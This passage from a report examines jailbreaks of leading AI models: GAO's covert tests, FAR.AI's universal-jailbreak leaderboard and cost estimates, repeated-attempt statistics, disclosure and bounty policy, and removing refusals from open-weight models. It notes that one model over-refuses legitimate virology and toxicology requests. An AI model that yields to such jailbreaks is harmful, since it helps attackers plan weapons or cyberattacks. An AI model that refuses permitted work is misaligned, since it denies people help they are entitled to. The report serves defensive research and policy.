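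Brinsa (2026), in a commentary on the tests titled *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from government, non-profit and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the previous answer. GAO had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a usable result, but every platform produced one in less than 12.

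GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. To judge this, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and checked that suggested materials and locations were real. They did not build or attack anything, and they could not verify every step. Even so, their check was more practical than that of Shen and colleagues, who just counted answers.

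GAO also found that the information was not new. The chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That is a capability gain for someone without research skills, but four tests can't show how large it would be for a typical user, especially since GAO's investigators were probably better researchers than the people they pretended to be.

All four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account, but only after the testing had finished. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day later, and GAO could not tell whether safeguards or faults were responsible. An attacker would have copied the plan by then, although the company could still have warned the police.

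The companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving their safeguards, and pointed out that their products had changed since the spring. OpenAI also reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. Brinsa takes this as a sign that grading answers one at a time misses what a whole conversation provides. That is plausible, because GTG-1002 got help with hacking through tasks that looked harmless separately. But the three bad answers could also be enough by themselves if they contained the plan's crucial details, in which case better refusals would fix the problem. If the plan came from combining harmless answers, OpenAI would need a safeguard that reads the whole conversation.

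### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI looked for techniques that an attacker could reuse. Its researchers gathered 67, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can combine in more than 100 million ways (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). On each model, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. They sent every attack as a message through the developer's programming interface, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and never adjusted it to the model's replies.

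FAR.AI's researchers wrote 72 harmful requests on each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half had an openly harmful aim. The rest were technical, and outside experts helped to remove any with a plausible innocent use. The researchers called a combination universal if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the requests on any one subject. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and stopped testing it on any subject where it failed on more than half.

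| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so an experienced attacker would hardly have needed to search for one. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its findings before publication so they could correct errors and improve their security, but it published no replies from them.

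Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually recognise the requests as dangerous. When Timm and colleagues asked them to classify all 360, Gemini labelled every one harmful and Grok all but one, though the researchers counted a refusal to classify as a "harmful" label. The models also rarely answered the requests without a jailbreak. In ten tries at each request, Grok answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Fable 5 none.

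### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on random combinations for each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. Roughly,

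expected cost = price per message × messages needed to test a combination × combinations tried before one works

If each message cost 10 cents, each combination took 20 messages to test, and one combination in 50 worked, the attacker would expect to spend $100. The researchers raise the estimate if the successful combinations resemble one another, because ten variations on one trick give an attacker fewer real chances than ten different tricks.

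The estimates by subject are easier to understand next to another of FAR.AI's measurements, the share of plainly worded requests that each company's system blocked before the model began to answer:

| Subject | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked at once | Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated cost | Grok 4.5, blocked at once | Grok 4.5, estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 99% | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 |
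| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Google and xAI blocked most biology requests immediately, and the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either company's model. Both companies evidently know how to build such a filter but had not extended it to the other subjects. Anthropic's system blocked every request in all five subjects. A developer can also succeed by other means. OpenAI's system blocked only about 1% of the chemistry requests at this stage, but GPT-5.6 Sol still withstood every chemistry attack.

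The amounts depend heavily on assumptions. Outside biology, an attacker who skipped the quick first check and tested every combination in full would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and up to $6,200 for Gemini. In its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI put the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at only $24, against $206 in the estimate that allows for near-duplicates. It also wrote that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject, although its researchers had found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

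The estimates of an attacker's costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out working time and the effort of replacing banned accounts. The estimates also rise with the price a company charges per message, so an expensive model would look more robust than a cheap one with identical safeguards.

The cost of an attack can be a poor guide to its difficulty in other ways too. AISI's automated attack on classifiers was cheap, but it took a huge number of queries and months of skilled work. FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks of that kind, which keep adapting to the target. To know how hard its model is to break, a developer would need to count queries, accounts and expert hours as well as dollars.

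### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if users can't reliably get practical help with the five subjects through the collected techniques, alone or combined. The standard requires only defences that some leading developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that compliance is impossible. Meeting the standard is weaker evidence about a model's safeguards than failing it, because the standard omits many attacks and all harms outside the five subjects.

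To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. A developer can monitor the model's private reasoning, which may reveal that it is about to comply even when the visible answer is disguised. It can also read signals from inside the model, as Anthropic's probes do, and run filters that take the earlier conversation into account. The researchers also recommend training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks instead of single ones. They attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of work on such layers. Anthropic had used Constitutional Classifiers since May 2025, and OpenAI had introduced layered defences for its ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

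*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would put useful pressure on the companies with the weakest defences, because attackers can choose the weakest model. But a fixed collection of attacks is easy to train against, so a model could pass without becoming much safer. FAR.AI has held some attacks back and plans to revise the collection. A bigger problem is that the standard sets no limit on false positives, so a developer could pass by blocking everything.

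### Why the results differ

FAR.AI tested newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which weren't available when GAO did its work in the spring. By July, Fable 5 also had an extra classifier that Anthropic had added to make the model available again. Newer safeguards probably explain part of the difference, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 either. GAO also used the chatbots through ordinary consumer accounts, whose safeguards may differ from those on the programming interface.

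Protection also varies with the kind of harm. FAR.AI's five subjects don't include attacks on the grid with firearms or drones, and companies have put most of their effort into preventing biological, chemical and cyber misuse. AISI's tests showed that jailbreaks can be much quicker to find for less protected subjects. Much of the information needed to plan such an attack, such as where a substation is or when a building is busy, also has legitimate uses.

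Explosives are the only subject that both tests covered. GAO concealed which two chatbots gave it information about bombs. They might have been Gemini and Grok, for which FAR.AI also found universal jailbreaks on explosives. If two of the four chatbots were picked at random, the chance of getting that pair would be one in six. If they were not Gemini and Grok, then at least one of Claude and ChatGPT gave GAO information about bombs in the spring, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's models a few months later.

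Persistence probably explains more. GAO's investigators talked to each chatbot for hours and could change their story after a refusal, much as Boko Haram's trained units did, while FAR.AI's attacks could not respond to anything the model wrote. Human judgement still helped in FAR.AI's test. The combinations the expert chose in advance were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as random ones for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

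The two organisations also defined success differently. If they had tested the quiz company's assistant, GAO would have checked whether a persistent player could get tonight's answer, and FAR.AI whether one trick would reveal three quarters of the season's answers. FAR.AI would count a trick that worked on 40% of the questions as a failure, but that trick would give a player who cared about one question a fair chance of winning. Terrorists planning a single attack are in a similar position to that player, whereas someone working through the many steps of making a biological weapon is more likely to need a technique that keeps working.

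GAO checked whether the information it obtained was usable, while FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct. Ferreira reported that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a framework that would grade these qualities separately, as capability gain and scope. This would make results easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

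Both results could be true of the same model, because a company can block every reusable trick in a large collection and still fail to stop a patient person with one goal.

### The latest figures, and the value of an early ban

Developers have released new models since July. The security company Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. The rates for chemical and biological weapons, respectively, are 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

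These rates look low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the chemical weapons figures, that gives:

| Model | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4%) | 7% | 25% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (2.3%) | 11% | 37% | 69% | 99% |
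| Gemini 4 Neon (5.7%) | 25% | 69% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who makes 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra has about an even chance of getting an answer, but only a 7% chance if OpenAI bans the account after five. Banning accounts early can reduce an attacker's chance of success more than using a model that resists each attempt better. Each attempt on Gemini 4 Neon is four times as likely to work as one on Astra, but an attacker with five attempts at Gemini is still less likely to succeed than one with 50 at Astra.

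A ban achieves this only if the attacker can't easily get another account. Ten accounts with five attempts each still allow 50 attempts, so the company also has to link accounts or make new ones hard to open. A ban also works better the earlier it comes. GAO's investigators began with ready-made prompts that every platform rejected, which gave all four companies an early warning. Those rejections would not have justified a ban, because such prompts may also come from students or curious customers, but they could have led a company to watch the account more closely for the next few hours.

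Real attempts are not independent. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, and 2.8% of the messages got past the models' defences. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about one in four, succeeded at all. Many of the others may have given up quickly, but the successful participants averaged 133 successful messages each, which suggests that skill made a great difference.

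The 51% figure is therefore too high for most people and too low for experts. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed within five attempts 41% of the time, so early bans offer less protection against the most skilled attackers. Early bans are still useful against them, because the same attacker would almost certainly succeed within 50 attempts.

Neither Gray Swan's rates nor FAR.AI's ranking counts the harmless requests that a model refuses. Fable 5 blocked all of FAR.AI's harmful requests, but it also refuses many legitimate requests in virology and toxicology. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that measures both kinds of refusal. The index covers 56 models and combines five sets of tests. Its score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same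 subjects. Refusing harmful requests has more weight, but a model that refused everything would not come top. The index for now covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and it tests only common jailbreak techniques.

### What a test that finds nothing proves

FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations included no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all possible combinations worked, the chance that n random ones would all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

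(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With n at 1,000, the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The test shows that working combinations are rare for these two models, but there are more than 100 million combinations, so each model could still have 300,000 that work.

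Timm and colleagues use the same bound to estimate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. This figure mostly reflects how much testing they did. Every model and subject with no universal jailbreak received the same amount of testing, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for biology, so the figure can't show whether Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many combinations and still found nothing, its estimate would have roughly doubled with no change in the models.

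The bound also applies only to techniques chosen at random from FAR.AI's own collection. An attacker may have a technique that isn't in it, or may adapt to the model's replies. Someone later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test can also find no jailbreaks because the grading misses successes. FAR.AI used an AI model to grade the answers and had people check 600 of them. The automatic grading had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, a combination that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. Grading errors can't fully explain the lack of biology jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The misses were probably concentrated among borderline answers, but some combinations that FAR.AI rejected may well have worked.

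The human check also included 200 randomly chosen responses to jailbreak attempts on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After a second look at disputed cases, the reviewers found no successes among them. By the same rule, at most about 1.5% of such responses would be successful. This suggests FAR.AI's techniques seldom worked on those two models even once, let alone on three quarters of the requests.

Ruling out very rare failures this way can take millions of tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a million gets a harmful answer, a tester would need three million requests without a failure. A popular chatbot may handle more than that in a day.

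In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it did. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows, so a developer can extend the trend to far more prompts than it tested. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry.

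Some invented figures show how a trend like this can turn into a problem:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful reply to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 |

A developer that tried 1,000 prompts once each would most likely see no harmful replies and might conclude that the model was safe. Using the probabilities from the same 1,000 prompts, the developer would expect harmful replies at 100,000 prompts and could improve the safeguards before release.

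Developers can use this method more easily than outsiders such as GAO and FAR.AI, because a developer can calculate the probability of a particular reply directly from the model, while an outsider may have to ask the same question many times and count how often that reply appears. The forecast also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. That is reasonable for millions of ordinary customers, but an attacker who invents a new technique is looking for prompts that the developer didn't test.

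## Reporting a jailbreak and getting it fixed

Finding a jailbreak makes a model safer only if the developer hears about it and acts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers make this needlessly hard. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Staff may have acted on the report without answering, but FAR.AI still easily found universal jailbreaks for the company's Grok 4.5 the following July.

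### Where a researcher can send a report

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. SpaceXAI's programme excludes problems with the company's models and refers people to the email address that Barton-Cooper used. Google and Meta also exclude jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

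Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal complaint form that warns that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works. Google could learn from a thumbs-down that one answer was bad, but not that the same technique works on hundreds of other requests.

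Companies may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that if a developer documents its model's risks, the record could help someone sue it for negligence. xAI may have stayed silent for this reason, or because its safety team was overworked.

Researchers take legal risks too, because testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Some companies promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company's reporting programme excludes them.

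### Bounties that require silence

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* describes a programme in which vetted researchers looked for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. The programme covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so someone who found a similar weakness in ChatGPT would have had to report it another way.

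Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither clearly allows a participant to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since anyone could use a published jailbreak until the developer blocked it. But that doesn't justify stopping a researcher from privately warning another developer. The non-disclosure agreements also put people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked them why anyone would sign one for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it.

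Anthropic has shown that a developer can accept jailbreak reports without requiring a non-disclosure agreement. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model. Researchers can tell other affected companies about their findings, and can publish them after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government had pressured it, not because such jailbreaks are more dangerous. They want similar channels for chemical and biological weapons. The timing supports their explanation, but Anthropic could answer that it has more reason to keep secrets when a leak could do more harm.

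The cyber programme doesn't pay, however. Anthropic has itself argued that without well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

Developers give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to test their safeguards, so it doesn't need a bounty programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI improved the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

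Unlike a criminal, AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model and the exact wording of the monitor's policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. FAR.AI, which used only a fixed collection of techniques, found no universal jailbreak for the same model. An ordinary attacker would therefore probably need longer than AISI did to find one, but someone who obtained a finished jailbreak could use it without AISI's access.

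By the launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Earlier, AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

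*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, described AISI's findings as the same pattern that had forced Fable 5 offline. But this time, the US government lifted its limits on access to GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the jailbreaks.

### Turning one example into a thousand

A developer who learns of a jailbreak needs to block similar ones too, or attackers can get round the fix by slightly changing the attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this from very few examples. They gave a language model a successful attack and had it try to write 1,000 similar ones aimed at different harmful requests. Then they trained a filter on these attacks and ordinary harmless messages, and adjusted its threshold to keep the number of refusals about the same.

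Suppose the quiz company discovers that a player got tonight's answer by asking in Welsh. It could have a model write 1,000 Welsh requests for other secret answers and train a filter to block them. The training data would also need harmless Welsh questions, or the filter might block everyone who writes in Welsh. The next player might try Breton, so the company would also want to test the filter on requests that differ from its examples.

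Peng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three models, including GPT-4o. They gave the filter one example of each of six kinds of attack, plus variants made from it. The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds then fell by 99.6%, so about four of every 1,000 that would have worked before still succeeded. For altered versions, the rate fell by 93.6%, leaving about 64 of every 1,000.

Training the filter on the extra examples as well as the original attacks cut the share of attacks that succeeded in the two tests combined from 12% to 1.3%. The researchers also tried blocking attacks that matched certain text patterns, which worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones.

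These results come from older models and six known kinds of attack, so they don't show how fast a company could repair a leading model today. Even after a repair, an attacker can keep trying altered versions of the attack until one works, though the repair makes this harder and gives the developer more chances to notice.

Developers now do much of this work before release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. With the best one it found, the model initially solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking test despite the safeguards, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. When OpenAI turned the blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak had barely weakened the model and the safeguards had stopped the attack.

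The zero result applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI still found others. OpenAI therefore continues the automated search after launch and has a rapid response team that reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests the system again. Anthropic works similarly, and blocked the technique described in Amazon's report within three weeks of the order against Fable 5.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite quick fixes like this to dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Google is right that the underlying weakness will take long-term work, since nobody knows how to remove it. But a company can often block a reported technique much sooner, which is enough to make a reporting programme worthwhile.

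Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid repair suits some dangers better than others. The developer has to learn of a jailbreak before criminals do much harm with it. An attacker who needs weeks of help may be unable to finish if the developer fixes the flaw in the second week, but when a single answer is enough, the repair protects only people targeted later.

### How far the comparison with software holds

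Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt coordinated disclosure, which the software industry has used for decades. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees to an embargo, often of a few months. The maker releases a patch, and the finder can then publish. When a flaw affects several makers, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and arrange a common date, as it has done since 1988.

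A software patch can close a flaw completely. If a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 letters, a programmer can make it reject longer names, and no long name can cause that crash again. A filter against a jailbreak has no such clear boundary, because it has to infer from examples whether a new message uses the same kind of jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues' theorem and AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol are both reasons to expect other jailbreaks to remain.

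An embargo that keeps a jailbreak private until it is fixed has no obvious end, so the developer and the finder need to agree on what counts as a repair. They might agree, for instance, that the original technique and a set of variants must fail when the finder tests them again. They also need to know how often the technique worked before the repair. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends including that frequency in reports about a model's outputs. A jailbreak that works on one try in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so a developer that tests it only ten times could think a useless repair had worked.

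In one way, jailbreaks are easier to fix than software flaws. A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect all its users at once, and attackers never see the changed filter. With software, customers may take months to install a patch, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak soon after it is fixed is therefore less risky than it would be for a software flaw, as long as no other company's model has the same weakness. Open-weight models don't have this advantage, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

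Jailbreaks often affect several companies, because a technique that works on one model may work on another. Software makers are familiar with this problem. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the disclosure of flaws in the programming language PHP in October with the disclosure of a flaw Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system. Both required several organisations to coordinate. Moussouris expects many more such cases as people use AI to examine the software that everyone depends on.

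AI tools also make embargoes harder to justify, because several people may find the same flaw at about the same time. On the oss-security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley wrote in April 2026 of being tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found with language models, assuming others could find them just as easily. Another participant had seen little evidence of this, having reported about a dozen flaws to one major project without being told that any were duplicates. The same worry applies to jailbreaks that a team can find within hours. That is a good reason to keep an embargo short, but not to publish before the developer has had any chance to respond.

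### Whether to publish a jailbreak

Publishing a jailbreak puts pressure on developers that ignore private reports. A researcher who gets only an automated reply may have no other way to make a company act. Publication also lets customers and governments learn about the risk, and alerts other developers to check their own models.

Attackers can also learn from a published jailbreak. Someone who reads about a software flaw may still have to write a program to exploit it, whereas a complete jailbreak prompt may be ready to paste. Shen and colleagues found that some prompts users shared in 2023 circulated for months. Even after one company blocks a prompt, people can try it on other companies' models.

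Much of this conflict goes away if researchers publish the news of a jailbreak without the method. They can put pressure on a developer by publishing the model's name, the kind of harm, the date of the report and whether the company has fixed the problem. Attackers would learn much less from this than from the prompt. Other developers need the method but can receive it privately. The disclosure about GPT-5.6 Sol roughly followed this pattern. The public learned that AISI had found universal jailbreaks, but not how they worked.

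Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar rules for non-disclosure agreements. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak was fixed or a set deadline had passed. They could also inform governments and any other developer whose models were affected. The companies would publish the standards they use to grade reports and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals.

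The hardest case is a dangerous jailbreak that is still unfixed at the disclosure deadline. Publishing a software flaw at that point at least lets customers protect themselves, perhaps by switching the program off. The possible victims of a chemical weapon can't do anything comparable, and even a general description of the jailbreak might help a skilled attacker. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a researcher whose report goes unanswered should therefore tell a government agency before telling the public. This requires an agency that is ready to receive the report.

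### One report for many developers

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models usually has to report it to each company separately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing systems. The study also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both companies' models.

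Their alternative is an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, which they designed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, it requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields for people who want to give more detail. Users can then download the report or choose which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it.

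Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that without their reporting tool, reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. When they released the tool on 1 July, it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, where, according to Carnegie Mellon University, experts will review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

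A reporting tool like FLARE-AI can get a report to the right company, but it can't make the company reply. It could also become a target, since a collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be useful to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally, but every organisation that receives a report still has to protect it.

Developers can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. This could work faster than a public system, because the companies can exchange details they wouldn't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

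One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer at once and pay the finder from a company-supported fund. It would also publish how long each model took to fix. Developers could no longer grade their own failures in private, and a company that ignored reports would look worse than its rivals.

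### What governments require

The US government's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse has a similar name but a different purpose. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that creates it under the Treasury Secretary. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches. A model might help to find those flaws, but the listed tasks do not include dealing with jailbreaks of the model.

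Participation is voluntary for AI companies. The order also encourages developers to give the government early access to new models, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the order is explicitly not intended to create a compulsory licensing system. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5. The order therefore did little to help developers predict how officials would react to a reported jailbreak.

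European law comes closer to a duty to report. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A serious incident means actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates and reports privately has caused no such harm, so the article would not normally require the developer to disclose it.

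Lawmakers could require developers to accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks, acknowledge them within a few days and record what they did in response. Unlike a rule that applied only after someone had been hurt, this requirement would cover the period when a repair could do the most good. It would also make ignoring a report like Barton-Cooper's legally riskier than answering it.

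## Models whose weights are public

Developers can fix a reported jailbreak quickly when a model runs only on their own servers. Once they publish its parameters, also called its weights, anyone can keep a copy, run it in private and change it, and most of the defences that companies rely on stop working.

### What a developer gives up

| Defence | Model on the company's servers | Downloaded model |
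|---|---|---|
| Account enforcement | The company can restrict or ban a user | There is no account |
| Cross-session monitoring | The company can compare requests over time | The company sees no requests |
| Safety classifiers | They check every exchange | They run only if the user wants them |
| Repairs | They protect everyone at once | They reach only people who install them |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
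| Refusal training | Users can't remove it | Anyone with some skill can remove it |

A company that offers an open-weight model through its own chatbot can still use all of these defences there, but an attacker can avoid them by downloading the model. The attacker also gets unlimited attempts, and nobody else sees the failures.

Someone who has the weights may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove the refusals that earlier training added. Other people disable the parts of the network that produce refusals, and call the result an "abliterated" model. Users can also download a model that someone else has altered. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labelled as having their safeguards removed. Many are probably variations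 on the same few originals.

Unaltered open-weight models often produce harmful outputs under attack too. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, two to ten times the rate for single-message attacks. Google's Gemma 3 resisted the two kinds of attack more evenly than Meta's Llama 3.3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3, so a developer's priorities matter even without safeguards outside the model.

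### Jailbreaks that transfer to closed models

Open-weight models can also help people attack closed ones. An attacker can search for jailbreaks on a private copy, then try the successful ones on a commercial chatbot.

Prompts developed for one model sometimes work very well on others, as they did when Shen and colleagues tried prompts meant for GPT-3.5 on other companies' models, but there is no typical success rate. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training, and examines what predicts it.

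They gave 20 open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, the same 10,329 jailbreak attempts, which combined 33 methods with 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every attempt ten times. Another AI model scored the answers from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully helpful and harmful one. The researchers then calculated

strength = average of the ten scores

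success = highest of the ten scores

An attempt that scores 0.8 every time has a strength of 0.8, while one that scores 0.8 once and zero nine times has a strength of 0.08. Both count as successful because each one's highest score is above the threshold of 0.5.

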